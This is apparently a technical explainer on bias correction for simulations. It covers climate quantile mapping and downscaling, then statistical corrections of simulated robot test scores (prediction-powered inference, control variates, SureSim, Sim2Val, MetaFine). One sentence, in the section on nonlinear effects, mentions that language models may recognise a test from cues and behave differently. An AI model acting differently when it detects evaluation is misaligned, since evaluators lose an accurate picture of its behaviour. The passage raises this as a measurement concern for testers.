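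These methods rely on the model's broad pattern of change, which is sometimes in the wrong place. Maraun, Shepherd and colleagues (2017), in *Towards process-informed bias correction of climate change simulations*, describe a model that puts the peak of western Europe's winter rain about 20 degrees of latitude too far south. In its simulated future, the storms and the peak move north. Mean correction reduces the rain in the south and increases it in the north until the present-day averages match the observations perfectly. When they apply the same factors to the future simulation, the rainfall peak moves south instead of north.

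### Quantile mapping

Quantile mapping corrects the whole distribution of values instead of only the mean. It has three steps:

1. Sort the simulated and the observed values from the same reference period.
2. Pair them by rank, the lowest with the lowest and so on up to the highest.
3. Replace each new simulated value with the observed value at the same rank, interpolating where necessary.

As a formula, y = Q<sub>obs</sub>(F<sub>sim</sub>(x)), where F<sub>sim</sub> turns a simulated value into its rank and Q<sub>obs</sub> turns the rank into an observed value. Here is a small invented case with five days of rain:

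| Rank | Simulated rain | Rain at the gauge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 mm | 0 mm |
| 2 | 2 mm | 0 mm |
| 3 | 4 mm | 3 mm |
| 4 | 6 mm | 8 mm |
| 5 | 10 mm | 20 mm |

The method changes 6 mm of rain on a new simulated day to 8 mm. A value of 8 mm lies halfway between the fourth and fifth ranks, so it becomes 14 mm. The method also turns the two days of light drizzle into dry days, which corrects a common fault of climate models. The table doesn't cover 12 mm, so the user has to extrapolate.

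The pairing ignores when the rain fell. Shuffling the gauge's days would produce the same table, so the method cannot be used to check whether the simulated rain is related to the real rain. Maraun and colleagues demonstrated this by mapping simulated temperatures in the Southern Ocean onto observed winter rainfall in Europe. The corrected "rainfall" looked reasonable even in years they had left out of the fit, because they compared only long-term distributions. They recommend checking properties that the correction did not adjust, such as the length of dry spells, and looking at some of the corrected series directly.

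Standard quantile mapping also assumes that the same correction applies at any time. *Scaled distribution mapping* (Switanek et al., 2017) points out that this assumption can alter the climate change a model projects. In the small table, the correction turns a simulated rise from 6 to 10 mm into a rise from 8 to 20 mm. Lange's method avoids most of this by building the simulated change into the target distribution first.

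### Spectral nudging

The methods so far adjust a simulation after it has finished. *Spectral nudging* corrects the large scale while a detailed regional model is running. At each time step, the program splits a field such as wind into long and short waves and pulls only the long waves towards a reference, which may be a global model or a reconstruction of past weather:

change in L = model's own change − (L − L<sub>ref</sub>)/τ

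The constant τ sets the strength of the pull. With τ = 10 hours, the pull alone would reduce a 2 m/s error in the large-scale wind to about 0.7 m/s in ten hours. The pull doesn't act on the short waves, so they develop according to the regional model's own physics.

The large scale influences the small scale but does not determine it. *On the Use of "Inflation" in Statistical Downscaling* (von Storch, 1999) cites experiments in which regional model runs diverged when they had identical large-scale conditions but slightly different starting states. A nudged model can therefore have the right wind over a whole country and still put a thunderstorm over the wrong town.

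### Maraun's objection to stretching coarse values

Quantile mapping becomes a problem when the observations have finer resolution than the simulation. Rainfall at a single gauge reaches more extreme values than rainfall averaged over a grid box. The mapping stretches the grid-box values until they vary as much as the gauge's, an effect climate scientists call *inflation*.

Maraun (2013), in *Bias Correction, Quantile Mapping, and Downscaling*, tested quantile mapping on 20 rain gauges inside a single 25 km grid box in the Harz Mountains in Germany. He mapped the simulated rain in the box onto each gauge separately, so that every gauge ended up with exactly the right distribution. When he averaged the 20 corrected series, the heaviest area-wide rainfall was about 30% too high, and too many days had no rain at any gauge. The corrected series were all stretched copies of the same simulated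 series, so heavy rain hit every gauge at once, when in reality it often hits some and misses others.

The mapping also changed trends. At one gauge, the simulated winter maxima declined over the decades. The mapping raised the highest values, which came early in the record, by about 80% and the later, lower ones by about 30%. As a result, the relative downward trend became 86% steeper.

Von Storch had explained the cause with a simple model. Let x be the large-scale value and y the local one, both with a variance of 1, and let

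y = ax + ε

where ε is local variation that is independent of x. Suppose a = 0.6, so that ε has a variance of 0.64. Two gauges in the same box share x, and here each has its own independent ε. Von Storch recommended adding random local variation instead of stretching the predictable part, ax. The table compares the results of the three approaches.

| Local estimate | Variance | Mean squared error | Correlation between gauges |
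|---|---|---|---|
| Predictable part only | 0.36 | 0.64 | 1 |
| Stretched to full variance | 1 | 0.80 | 1 |
| Random variation added | 1 | 1.28 | 0.36 |
| Real gauges | 1 | – | 0.36 |

Stretching increases the squared error, as von Storch showed. Adding random variation increases it even more, because the invented fluctuations do not match the real ones on any given day. But random variation gives the two gauges the right relationship to each other, which also gives their average the right variance.

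The choice therefore depends on whether the user wants a prediction or a simulation. Maraun made this distinction in his *Reply to "Comment on 'Bias Correction, Quantile Mapping, and Downscaling'"* (2014), which answered the climate researcher G. Bürger's defense of inflation. Bürger argued that inflation did not affect trends and that Maraun treated local trends as if they had to follow large-scale ones. Maraun replied that a regression can allow for a different trend at each place, whereas inflation multiplies every trend by a factor with no physical basis.

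He also tested inflation as a way to forecast extremes, using artificial data and a threshold that the real values exceeded 5% of the time. On a scale where 0 means no better than always forecasting the long-run frequency, the inflated forecast scored −0.28 when the predictor had a correlation of 0.7 with the outcome, the uninflated forecast scored −0.01, and a forecast that gave a probability scored 0.20.

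Glahn's *Comment on "Bias Correction, Quantile Mapping, and Downscaling"* (2016) defends inflation. Glahn agrees that probabilities would be an excellent choice if users accepted them, but many users need a single value, and inflation is one workable way to forecast rare events more often. This defence is reasonable for a forecaster whose users prefer false alarms to missed storms, but it does not help a tester who needs a realistic environment, because an inflated field still puts heavy rain on every gauge at once.

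Maraun does not always call for added detail. Someone interested only in long-term averages should correct the mean and leave the variability alone, and someone who needs the total rainfall of a large river basin should correct that total directly. Temperature may cause less trouble than rain, because much of its local variation comes from altitude, which does not change from day to day. But the local detail can still be wrong. Maraun and colleagues compared a site in California's Central Valley with a higher one in the Sierra Nevada. The corrected model kept the valley about 2 °C warmer nearly every day, but in reality the valley was colder on some days.

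### Correcting coarsely, then generating detail

Lange's method for a large international comparison of climate impacts corrects bias before adding fine detail. It first averages the observations to the model's grid, so that both describe areas of the same size, and corrects the bias at that scale. It then adds the finer detail using random variation based on the original observations.

In *Debias Coarsely, Sample Conditionally*, Wan, Chen and colleagues (2023) follow the same order with machine learning. They start with many snapshots from a fast, coarse simulator and from an accurate, detailed one that stands in for reality. The snapshots are not paired, because two turbulent flows soon diverge even from nearly identical starts. In the first stage, they reduce the accurate snapshots to the coarse grid and compute an *optimal transport* map. This map changes the coarse simulator's snapshots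 as little as possible overall while giving them the distribution of the reduced accurate ones.

The second stage uses a diffusion model, a neural network that turns random noise into a sample step by step. It is trained only on the detailed snapshots. Given a corrected coarse snapshot, it generates a fine field that matches the snapshot at the coarse grid points. Different noise gives a different fine field for the same snapshot.

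Wan and colleagues tested the method on two idealised fluid flows. These are the results for a two-dimensional flow with the grid made eight times finer in each direction, where lower is better in both columns:

| Method | Error in energy across wavelengths | Error in local distributions |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion without coarse correction | 0.79 | 73.16 |
| Interpolation, then quantile mapping | 0.67 | 2.19 |
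| Coarse correction, then interpolation | 0.52 | 1.46 |
| Coarse correction, then diffusion | 0.06 | 1.40 |

The energy error is the average absolute value of the logarithm of the ratio of generated to true energy. If the logarithms are natural, an error of 0.79 means the energy is typically off by a factor of 2.2, and an error of 0.06 means a factor of 1.06. The diffusion model could not correct a biased coarse snapshot because the detail it generated had to agree with the bias. At sixteen times finer resolution, the full method again had the smallest error in both columns. On one other measure of distance between distributions, interpolation followed by quantile mapping did slightly better at both resolutions.

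The experiment supports removing the coarse bias first, but it used far more data than most testers will have. Wan and colleagues fitted the transport map with 90,000 snapshots from each side. They tested whether the generated flows had the right statistics, but that doesn't show whether a particular vortex is in the right place. The fields generated from a given coarse snapshot also varied more at 16 times the coarse resolution than at 8 times, as expected when the coarse grid holds less information.

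Later work applies diffusion models to climate data. *Generate the Forest before the Trees* (2025) generates the coarse structure first and adds detail in stages, which reduces computation because it processes up to half as many pixels. A single model trained on a 0.25-degree grid worked with several much coarser climate models. *IPSL-AID* (2026) reports that a model that learned local detail from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather, accurately reproduces fine-scale variability and extreme events. There are no observations of a future climate to check the extremes against.

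*High-Resolution Climate Projections Using Diffusion-Based Downscaling of a Lightweight Climate Emulator* (2026) compares two diffusion methods. Both reproduced the large-scale climate, including the jet streams and the tropical rain belt. Their rainfall differed most along the tropical convergence zones, where they added the most detail. Both also recovered the cool high ground of the Rocky Mountains, which smoother methods missed. Because mountains stay in place, many days of past weather can confirm that kind of detail, but they can't confirm the position of a single tropical downpour. Comparing two models is an easy way to find doubtful detail, though models trained on the same data may make the same mistake.

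### A radio simulator with errors in the wrong order

Errors can also have fine structure over time. In *GAIA*, Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied ultra-wideband radio, which measures the distance between a vehicle and radio units on traffic cones around a road work zone. Obstacles can block the direct path and cause large errors, often for many readings in a row. They adjusted a simulator to match summary statistics of the errors in a real outdoor dataset.

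| Error statistic | Real data | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | −0.04 m | 0.17 m | 0.07 m |
| 95th percentile | 0.51 m | 1.06 m | 0.63 m |
| 99th percentile | 1.13 m | 1.85 m | 0.90 m |
| Outlier rate | 1.2% | 5.6% | 0.7% |
| Mean burst length | 5.7 | 2.6 | 3.2 |
| 95th percentile of burst length | 29 | 9 | 12 |

Calibration brought every statistic closer to its real value. The tails and the outlier rate improved a lot, although the simulator went from producing too many extreme errors to producing too few. Bursts of errors were still much too short.

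Burst length matters to any program that smooths its readings. If a program averages the last ten distances, a single error of 1 m moves the average by 10 cm, but ten such errors in a row move it by the full metre. A simulator that produces the right number of errors in bursts that are too short would therefore make the program look more reliable than it is. Tang and colleagues used the simulator only for additional stress tests and for comparing parts of their method, and based their main conclusions on real data.

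They also compared five programs for cleaning up the distance readings, and the ranking by mean squared error only partly carried over from simulation to reality. The best two were the same in both, with the winner's error 51% lower than the runner-up's in simulation and 18% lower on real data. The other three came out in the opposite order. The short bursts may not be the reason for this reversal, because the simulated tests also used harsher conditions and different layouts.

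### What the tester can report

A large-scale correction supports statements about averages over areas wider than the anchor spacing, and about trends across several anchors. It may also support a ranking of competing systems if the unchecked detail affects them all about equally, but that assumption should be tested.

The correction does not support conclusions that depend on local detail, whether they concern a single case, an extreme value or a threshold. The lowest corrected grip in the corridor, 0.486, comes entirely from the unverified dip. If the robot needs a grip of at least 0.50, the safety of the whole floor depends on whether the dip is real.

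A short table next to the result can tell readers what the anchors checked. For the corridor, it might look like this:

| Item to report | Corridor example |
|---|---|
| Anchors | Five grip readings, 20 m apart, standard error 0.01 |
| Correction | Add −0.085 + 0.0005x to the simulated grip |
| Finest scale checked | No waves shorter than 40 m |
| Detail left unchecked | All shorter variation, including the dip at 42 m |
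| Statements supported | Average grip and its trend along the corridor |
| Statements not supported | Grip at one spot, lowest grip, safety at every point |
| Effect of the detail on the result | Success rate with the dip, without it and with it moved |

Generated detail needs its own entry listing the generator's training data and which statistics were compared with real ones. Otherwise, a realistic picture of the floor would look like a measurement.

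### When small details change the overall result

The table includes the last row because unchecked detail can affect even an average when the response to that detail is nonlinear. Braking distance is proportional to 1/grip, so slippery spots lengthen it more than grippy spots shorten it. If grip varies slightly around an average m with standard deviation s, the average braking distance increases by a fraction of about (s/m)². With s = 0.05 and m = 0.54, the increase is less than 1%, which the company can ignore.

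The effect can be much larger when the outcome depends on a threshold. Suppose there is a side door at 42 m, and in 20% of deliveries the robot has to brake there from 2 m/s with 40 cm of room. With the corrected grip of 0.536 beside the dip, it needs 38 cm and stops in time. With the grip of 0.486 in the dip, it needs 42 cm and hits the door. The dip covers 3% of the floor and barely changes the average grip, but it causes a collision in a fifth of the deliveries.

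The engineer can look for such effects without any new real measurements by running the test three times: with the dip as simulated, with the dip removed, and with the dip moved a few metres. If the success rate stays the same, the company can use the result without knowing whether the dip exists. If it changes by as much as 20 percentage points, a grip reading at 42 m is more useful than another reading between two existing anchors elsewhere.

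Some systems react to details that have no physical effect on the task, as the robot policies did when Li and colleagues wrapped the arm in gift paper. Language models may likewise recognise a test from small cues and behave differently. If every simulated run contains such a cue, the reaction becomes a systematic error. The engineer can check for these reactions by varying colours, textures or wording, as with the dip, but the result applies only to the system tested. A robot with a different camera might ignore the gift paper and react to the pattern on the floor.

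## Correcting the score instead of the simulator

If the delivery company only wants to know the share of deliveries that succeed, it can leave the simulated floor as it is and correct the final score, without finding out whether the dip at 42 m exists. A few dozen paired runs show how far off the simulated success rate is on average, and many more simulated runs make the rest of the estimate precise.

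### How the bias cancels

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues developed the method in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) for scientists who have a few trusted measurements and many machine-learning predictions, such as predicted protein structures. Treating the predictions as measurements would carry their bias into the result, and using only the measurements would waste the predictions. In a simulated test, the simulated outcomes take the place of the predictions.

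Let Y<sub>i</sub> be the real outcome of paired run *i* and f(X<sub>i</sub>) its simulated outcome, with 1 for success and 0 for failure. There are *n* pairs and *N* further simulated runs on other cases X̃<sub>j</sub>. The estimate of the real success rate is

μ̂ = (1/*N*) Σ<sub>j</sub> f(X̃<sub>j</sub>) + (1/*n*) Σ<sub>i</sub> (Y<sub>i</sub> − f(X<sub>i</sub>))

The first term is the simulated average and the second is the rectifier. On average over many repetitions of the whole procedure, the estimate equals

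E[f] + E[Y] − E[f] = E[Y]

The simulator's average appears twice with opposite signs, so its bias cancels, however large. Even a simulator that scored by coin toss would give an unbiased estimate, though a very imprecise one.

The cancellation requires the paired cases and the further simulated cases to come from the same population, which random selection ensures. It also requires that the engineer has not tuned the simulator on those pairs, because tuning would make the remaining differences understate the simulator's error on new cases.

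The two averages come from separate cases, so their variances add up:

Var(μ̂) = Var(f)/*N* + Var(Y − f)/*n*

An approximate 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 times the square root of this variance on either side of the estimate. With thousands of simulated runs, the first term is close to zero, and the precision depends on how much the real-minus-simulated difference varies from pair to pair. A simulator that scored every case exactly 14 points too high would be perfect here, because the difference would never vary. Survey statisticians have long used the same formula and call it the *difference estimator*.

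### Choosing a weight for the simulator

The plain correction can be less precise than ignoring the simulator. If simulated and real outcomes have little to do with each other, subtracting one from the other adds the simulator's scatter to that of the real trials. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, therefore introduce a weight λ that determines how much the simulated results count:

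μ̂<sub>λ</sub> = Ȳ + λ ( f̄<sub>further</sub> − f̄<sub>paired</sub> )

Here Ȳ is the average of the real trials, and the bracket is the difference between the simulator's average on the further cases and its average on the paired ones. If the simulated robot did worse on the paired cases than on the further ones, the paired cases were probably harder than usual, so the formula raises the real average. Setting λ = 0 uses the real trials alone, and λ = 1 gives the plain correction. The bracket averages zero over repeated draws of the cases, so the estimate is unbiased for any λ fixed in advance.

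Simulation specialists know this as the method of *control variates*: to estimate one average more precisely, they use a related quantity whose average they know well. Luo and colleagues derive the best weight for robot tests. The variance of the weighted estimate is

Var(μ̂<sub>λ</sub>) = Var(Y)/*n* − 2λ Cov(Y, f)/*n* + λ² Var(f) (1/*n* + 1/*N*)

Setting the derivative with respect to λ to zero gives

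λ* = (*N*/(*N* + *n*)) · Cov(Y, f)/Var(f)

and inserting this weight into the variance gives

Var(μ̂<sub>λ*</sub>) = (Var(Y)/*n*) · (1 − (*N*/(*N* + *n*)) ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between real and simulated outcomes within pairs. When simulated runs are plentiful, *N*/(*N* + *n*) is close to 1 and the variance is about 1 − ρ² times that of the real trials alone.

The variance is a parabola in λ with its minimum at λ*, so it has the same value at 0 and 2λ*. If λ* is below one half, the plain correction (λ = 1) is therefore less precise than the real trials alone (λ = 0).

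### Fifty paired runs

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the company runs 50 randomly chosen deliveries both in the corridor and in the simulator.

| | Simulated success | Simulated failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real success | 32 | 1 | 33 |
| Real failure | 8 | 9 | 17 |
| Total | 40 | 10 | 50 |

The real robot succeeded in 33 of 50 deliveries, or 66%, and the simulated robot succeeded in 80%. Of 1,000 further simulated deliveries, 82% succeeded. One pair has a difference of +1 and eight have −1, so the rectifier is (1 − 8)/50 = −0.14. The plain correction gives 0.82 − 0.14 = 0.68.

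For its standard error, the engineer needs the variance of the differences, which is 9/50 − 0.14² = 0.160:

√(0.160/50 + 0.148/1000) = 0.058

The weighted version needs the covariance, 32/50 − 0.66 × 0.80 = 0.112, and the variance of the simulated outcomes, 0.80 × 0.20 = 0.16. The best weight is (1000/1050) × 0.112/0.16 = 0.67, and the estimate is

0.66 + 0.67 × (0.82 − 0.80) = 0.673

The correlation is 0.112/√(0.2244 × 0.16) = 0.59, so ρ² is 0.35 and the variance falls by a third.

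| Method | Estimate | Standard error | Equivalent real trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated runs alone | 0.82 | 0.012 | – |
| Real trials alone | 0.66 | 0.067 | 50 |
| Plain correction | 0.68 | 0.058 | 67 |
| Weighted correction | 0.673 | 0.055 | 75 |

The simulated runs alone have by far the smallest standard error, but that error doesn't account for their bias. The weighted correction is as precise as about 75 real trials would be, so 1,050 simulated runs have saved the company 25 real ones. The corrected estimate's 95% interval still runs from about 57% to 78%.

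More simulation would hardly help. The next table shows how many real trials 50 pairs are equivalent to if simulated runs are unlimited and the tester uses the best weight.

| Correlation within pairs | Equivalent real trials |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 55 |
| 0.5 | 67 |
| 0.7 | 98 |
| 0.9 | 263 |
| 0.95 | 513 |

For yes-or-no outcomes, a bias in the simulator also limits the correlation ρ between simulated and real results. With success rates of 66% in reality and 80% in simulation, ρ could not exceed 0.70 even if the simulated robot succeeded every time the real one did. Improving the simulator first can therefore make the later correction more precise.

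### Splitting a budget

A company with a fixed budget has to decide how many real trials to give up for simulated ones. Luo and colleagues do not give a rule for this, but one follows from their variance formula. Let *M* be the total number of simulated runs, including those in the pairs. The variance is then

Var(Y) · ( (1 − ρ²)/*n* + ρ²/*M* )

The first part is the variation that the simulator can't predict, which only real trials average out. The second is the variation it can predict, which simulated runs average out. The best split is the one at which an extra euro lowers the variance equally on either side:

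*M*/*n* = √( ρ²/(1 − ρ²) × cost of a real trial / cost of a simulated run )

Suppose a real delivery costs €20 and a simulated one €0.20. With a correlation of 0.59, the company should run about seven simulated deliveries for each real one. These are some ways to spend €1,000:

| Real trials | Simulated runs | Equivalent real trials |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 50 |
| 47 | 300 | 67 |
| 40 | 1,000 | 60 |
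| 25 | 2,500 | 38 |

Spending half the money on simulation would be worse than not using the simulator at all. The best number of simulated runs per real trial is proportional to the square root of the ratio of real to simulated cost, so if simulated runs became a hundred times cheaper, the company should run only ten times as many per real trial.

Simulation is worth using only if it is cheap enough given the correlation ρ between simulated and real results. At a correlation of 0.59, a simulated run has to cost less than about 11% as much as a real trial, and at 0.3, less than about 2.4%. This rule leaves out the cost of building the simulator and matching the scenes, which the company pays even if it runs only a few simulated deliveries. The rule also requires an estimate of ρ before the main test. A rough estimate from a first batch of pairs is usually sufficient, because small departures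 from the best split between real and simulated runs reduce precision only slightly.

### SureSim: two policies and 120 objects

Badithela and colleagues applied the plain correction to a robot arm, in a framework they call SureSim. They tested two policies on their collection of about 120 objects. The first was a diffusion policy, which generates movements from random noise. They had trained it on 200 demonstrations of one task, putting a tomato on a plate, and tested how well it handled other objects. The second was π<sub>0</sub>, a general-purpose model that follows written instructions. They fine-tuned it to put a named object into a box, using 40 demonstrations for each of seven objects.

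They generated a 3D model of each real object from a single photograph. For the additional simulated runs, they used a separate library of more than 2,100 digital objects, after removing types, such as plates, that were not in the real collection. The real robot received partial credit in steps of 0.25, such as 0.5 for grasping an object but failing to place it.

With the diffusion policy, each "trial" was one object's average score over five starting positions, so the 60 pairs in each analysis represented 300 physical attempts. Badithela and colleagues drew 60 of the 120 objects at random, calculated a 90% confidence interval, and repeated this 100 times. With real results alone, the interval's average width was 0.187. Adding 700 simulated objects narrowed it by 14.4%, to 0.16. SureSim saved over 25% of the real trials that the real-only method would need for an equally narrow interval.

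The table shows the average results for both policies. The last row leaves out the one difficult starting position for π<sub>0</sub>.

| Test | Correlation | Variance of real score | Variance of real minus simulated | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion policy | 0.70 | 0.104 | 0.054 | Over 25% |
| π<sub>0</sub>, four positions | 0.59 | 0.138 | 0.090 | Over 20% |
| π<sub>0</sub>, three easy positions | −0.05 | 0.014 | 0.029 | None |

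(The paper's text gives 0.72 for the first correlation.) From the three easy positions, the real score averaged 0.983. The differences within pairs varied twice as much as the real scores, so more simulation could not help. With four positions, the intervals stopped narrowing after about 500 additional simulated runs because the uncertainty in the rectifier remained.

### The price of a guarantee

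The variance formula predicts that SureSim would narrow the diffusion policy's interval by about 25%, given variances of 0.104 and 0.054, but Badithela and colleagues found a reduction of 14%. Much of the discrepancy probably comes from the kind of interval they used.

The usual interval is reliable only if the average is roughly normally distributed and its variance is well estimated, and both conditions can fail in small samples. Suppose real and simulated outcomes agreed in all 50 of the company's pairs. The estimated variance of the rectifier would be zero, and the 95% interval would extend only 2.4 points on either side of the simulated success rate. But 50 agreements are compatible with disagreement in up to about 6% of all deliveries, and if the real robot failed in all of those, the simulated rate would be about 6 points too high.

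SureSim's intervals are valid for any number of trials, as long as the cases are independent draws from one population and the scores lie within known limits. SureSim computes them with a betting method by Waudby-Smith and Ramdas. For each candidate value of the true average, the algorithm starts with a stake of 1 and bets that successive results will deviate from that value. If the candidate is correct, no betting strategy has an expected profit, and the probability of the stake ever growing tenfold is at most 10%. The algorithm discards every candidate for which the stake grows tenfold, and the remaining values form a 90% interval.

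The bets have to be small enough to survive the worst possible result, so wide limits mean cautious bets. A real score lies between 0 and 1. SureSim combines the real and simulated scores into a single list of numbers, in which each paired object contributes

f(X<sub>i</sub>) + ((*n* + *N*)/*n*) (Y<sub>i</sub> − f(X<sub>i</sub>))

while an object without a real trial contributes only its simulated score. With 60 pairs and 700 further objects, the factor in front of the difference is 12.7, and the algorithm has to allow for values from −12.7 to 13.7. One extreme value could then shift the average of all 760 numbers by up to 0.035, compared with 0.017 for one real score among 60. The algorithm has to guard against such values even if the real differences are mostly small, which uses up part of the gain.

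An older, two-stage version calculates one interval for the rectifier and another for the simulated average, then adds their widths. The combined interval is wider than necessary because the two errors will rarely both be at their worst in the same direction. The method also has to divide the permitted 10% risk of error between the two intervals. Badithela and colleagues gave 9% to the rectifier and 1% to the simulated average. The 1% limit was so strict that the combined interval was still narrowing toward its best width at 50,000 additional simulated runs.

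### Sim2Val: driving tests and a learned correction

Luo and colleagues report much larger gains from their replayed drives. They averaged two measures, the closest distance to another vehicle and the distance from the centre of the lane. Both are continuous, and their real and simulated values had a correlation above 0.9.

| Measure | Pairs | Further simulated runs | Reduction in variance |
|---|---|---|---|
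| Closest vehicle, intersections | 138 | 781 | 82.9% |
| Closest vehicle, curvy roads | 75 | 423 | 69.5% |
| Lane centring, intersections | 138 | 781 | 81.7% |

For lane centring on curvy roads, they report a reduction of 74.3%, but the two variances printed beside it imply over 90%. In the first row, the 138 pairs and the further simulated runs gave an estimate as precise as 807 real drives would have. The number of simulated runs limited this result more than the quality of the simulator did. With *N* = 781 further runs and *n* = 138 pairs, *N*/(*N* + *n*) is 0.85, so even a perfect correlation would have reduced the variance by only 85%.

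When the correlation is low, Luo and colleagues train a small model to predict the real measurement from the simulated one and from features of the scene, then use the prediction in place of the raw simulated result. They tested this on the nuPlan driving dataset, pairing a simple simulation in which other cars follow fixed paths with a detailed one, standing in for reality, in which they react. With 565 pairs at intersections and 1,320 additional runs of the simple simulation, using the raw results reduced the variance by up to 22%, and using the learned predictions reduced it by up to 35%. Training on other types of scene also helped, which reduced the number of pairs needed from the scene of interest. Whether gaps measured on earlier tasks remain valid for a new system needs to be checked separately.

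If the training data do come from the same pairs, fewer pairs are left for the final estimate. In the company's example, setting aside 10 of the 50 pairs for training would help only if it raised the correlation from 0.59 to at least 0.70. Luo and colleagues had this problem with a four-legged robot that had to follow speed commands. Across 200 pairs, real and simulated tracking errors had a correlation of only 0.07, and the simulator reduced the variance by 0.3%. A model trained on 50 of the pairs raised the correlation to 0.62, but the variance of the final estimate fell by only about 6% because it used only the remaining 150 pairs.

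### When the stated interval is too narrow

The control-variate method estimates the best weight and the remaining variance from the pairs. Badithela and colleagues tested whether its intervals contain the true value as often as they should. To have a known true value, they used one lighting setup of their simulator as "reality" and another as the simulation, and treated the average over 400 held-out cases as the truth. The share of intervals that contained this average could fall as they added simulated runs.

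Badithela and colleagues found the same problem in artificial data with 100 pairs and a correlation of 0.97. Except at the 99% confidence level, the control-variate intervals contained the true value too rarely whenever they were narrower than SureSim's. The researchers attribute this to a variance estimate that can be too low in small samples, a risk that grows as more simulated runs shrink the stated interval.

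These intervals used Chebyshev's inequality, which makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution but needs the true variance or an upper bound on it. An estimate from a few dozen pairs is neither. At the 90% level, the inequality gives an interval of 3.2 standard errors on either side, about twice the usual width. At 99%, this grows to 10 standard errors, so SureSim's intervals are much narrower for very strict guarantees.

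Luo and colleagues say that estimating the weight from the same pairs introduces a very small bias, and they recommend using separate data to remove it. The other group's concern is the interval, which can be too narrow even when the estimate is nearly unbiased. With hundreds of pairs and a moderate confidence level, the weighted estimate with an ordinary interval is a sensible choice. A company with 50 pairs that wants to make a safety claim should accept the wider guaranteed interval, or at least set the weight in advance using earlier pairs.

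### MetaFine: three sets of 20 pairs

In *Beyond Binary Success*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) include the plain correction in MetaFine, a framework for testing robots on delicate manipulation. In their trial, an arm had to grasp an E-shaped object. They built the simulated scene from a scan of the real workspace. MetaFine selects the paired cases itself, so a laboratory can't choose easy ones.

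The experiment covered two policies, π<sub>0</sub> and its later version π<sub>0.5</sub>. Each had 1,000 simulated runs, three separate sets of 20 pairs, and 300 further real runs as a reference.

| Policy | Set | 20 real trials alone | Corrected estimate | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π<sub>0.5</sub> | 1 | 75% | 70% | 65.0% |
| π<sub>0.5</sub> | 2 | 55% | 66% | 65.0% |
| π<sub>0.5</sub> | 3 | 75% | 71% | 65.0% |
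| π<sub>0</sub> | 1 | 65% | 57% | 60.3% |
| π<sub>0</sub> | 2 | 65% | 57% | 60.3% |
| π<sub>0</sub> | 3 | 55% | 62% | 60.3% |

The standard deviation of the three estimates fell from 11.5 to 2.6 percentage points for π<sub>0.5</sub> and from 5.8 to 2.9 for π<sub>0</sub>. The largest deviation from the reference also fell, from 10 to 6 points for π<sub>0.5</sub> and from 5.3 to 3.3 for π<sub>0</sub>. Xu and colleagues conclude that the correction meaningfully improves precision even with 20 pairs.

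Their own paired outcomes make this doubtful. Over all 60 pairs, the real and simulated results disagreed 19 times for π<sub>0.5</sub> and 15 times for π<sub>0</sub>, giving correlations of about 0.32 and 0.48. The best weights would have been about 0.30 and 0.46, both below one half, so the plain correction should have been slightly less precise than the real trials alone. For π<sub>0.5</sub>, the variance formula predicts a typical error of about 12.5 points with the correction and 10.4 without it.

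The small spread could be luck, since each policy had only three sets, but independent draws would produce estimates this close only about 4% of the time for π<sub>0.5</sub> and 6% for π<sub>0</sub>. The way the sets were drawn may also have made them more alike than independent sets would be. Either way, a simulator with a correlation of 0.32 is unlikely to reduce the spread fourfold in other laboratories. With the best weight, the variance would fall by about 10% for π<sub>0.5</sub> and 22% for π<sub>0</sub>.

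### What a corrected average leaves out

The correction is unbiased only for the population from which the pairs come. SureSim's real objects and its additional simulated objects came from different collections. Badithela and colleagues assume that both collections represent the same population, and they show that the simulated scores have similar distributions. But for π<sub>0</sub> with four starting positions, the average simulated score was 0.820 on the paired objects and 0.772 on the others. The average real score was 0.825, so the corrected estimate is 0.772 + 0.005 = 0.777. If the two collections differ in difficulty, this estimate has moved about 5 points from the real average towards a population that nobody tested in reality. Some of the difference between the simulated averages may be due to chance, but the formula treats all of it as chance.

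The rectifier also depends on the recorded real outcomes being correct. If an automatic grader decided which deliveries succeeded, correcting for its errors requires a separate comparison with human judgements.

A good average can hide rare, serious failures. Luo and colleagues note that average performance may not capture what matters for safety, and they suggest extending their method to the worst outcomes. The original method by Angelopoulos and colleagues already covers quantiles, by correcting the share of outcomes below a threshold instead of the average outcome. Suppose 4% of simulated stops are longer than 50 cm. In 50 paired stops, three real stops exceed that limit but only one simulated stop does, and it is paired with one of those three. The rectifier is +4 points, so the corrected share is 8%, with a standard error of 2.8 points. The standard error is large for such a small share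 because the real and simulated results differed in only two pairs.

A rectifier of zero does not show that the simulator is accurate. If eight of the company's deliveries had succeeded only in simulation and eight only in reality, the two averages would match, although the simulator would have been wrong about 16 of 50 deliveries. The actual rectifier of −0.14 also does not show whether the grip, the camera images or the door at 42 m caused the eight real failures that the simulator missed. To find out, the engineer has to watch the recordings of those eight runs.

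## Checking that the correction holds for a new system

The rectifier of −14 points was calculated from one robot's 50 paired deliveries. Suppose the company later collects pairs for robots A to D and then buys a fifth model, E. Testing E only in the simulator and reusing the correction from the other four would save a lot of work, but this is valid only if the simulator's results are off in the same way for E as for the others.

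### Why the error depends on the system

Robots A to D might approach the side door at 1 m/s. They need about 9.5 cm to brake on the ordinary floor and 10.5 cm in the simulated dip, so they stop within the available 40 cm either way. Robot E approaches at 2 m/s and needs 38 cm on the ordinary floor but 42 cm in the dip. The simulator is the same, but E is the first robot whose success depends on whether the real floor has that dip, which nobody has verified.

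What a system perceives also matters. Li and colleagues put a real photograph behind their simulated scenes, which works as long as the camera stays still. In *PolaRiS*, Jain, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out that most general-purpose robot policies now also use a camera on the robot's wrist, and a fixed photograph cannot show what that camera sees as it moves.

*AutoEval* contains an extreme case of a correction failing on a new system. It tested six policies on a real arm and in simulated scenes built by the method of Li and colleagues, with 50 trials per policy and task. On one task, putting a plastic eggplant into a sink, Open π<sub>0</sub> (an open-source reproduction of π<sub>0</sub>) succeeded in 47 of 50 real trials but only 6 of 50 simulated ones. For the other five policies, the simulated rate was at most 6 points too high, mainly because they almost never succeeded in either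 setting. A rectifier calculated from those five would have been −2 points, lowering Open π<sub>0</sub>'s simulated rate from 12% to 10% when its real rate was 94%.

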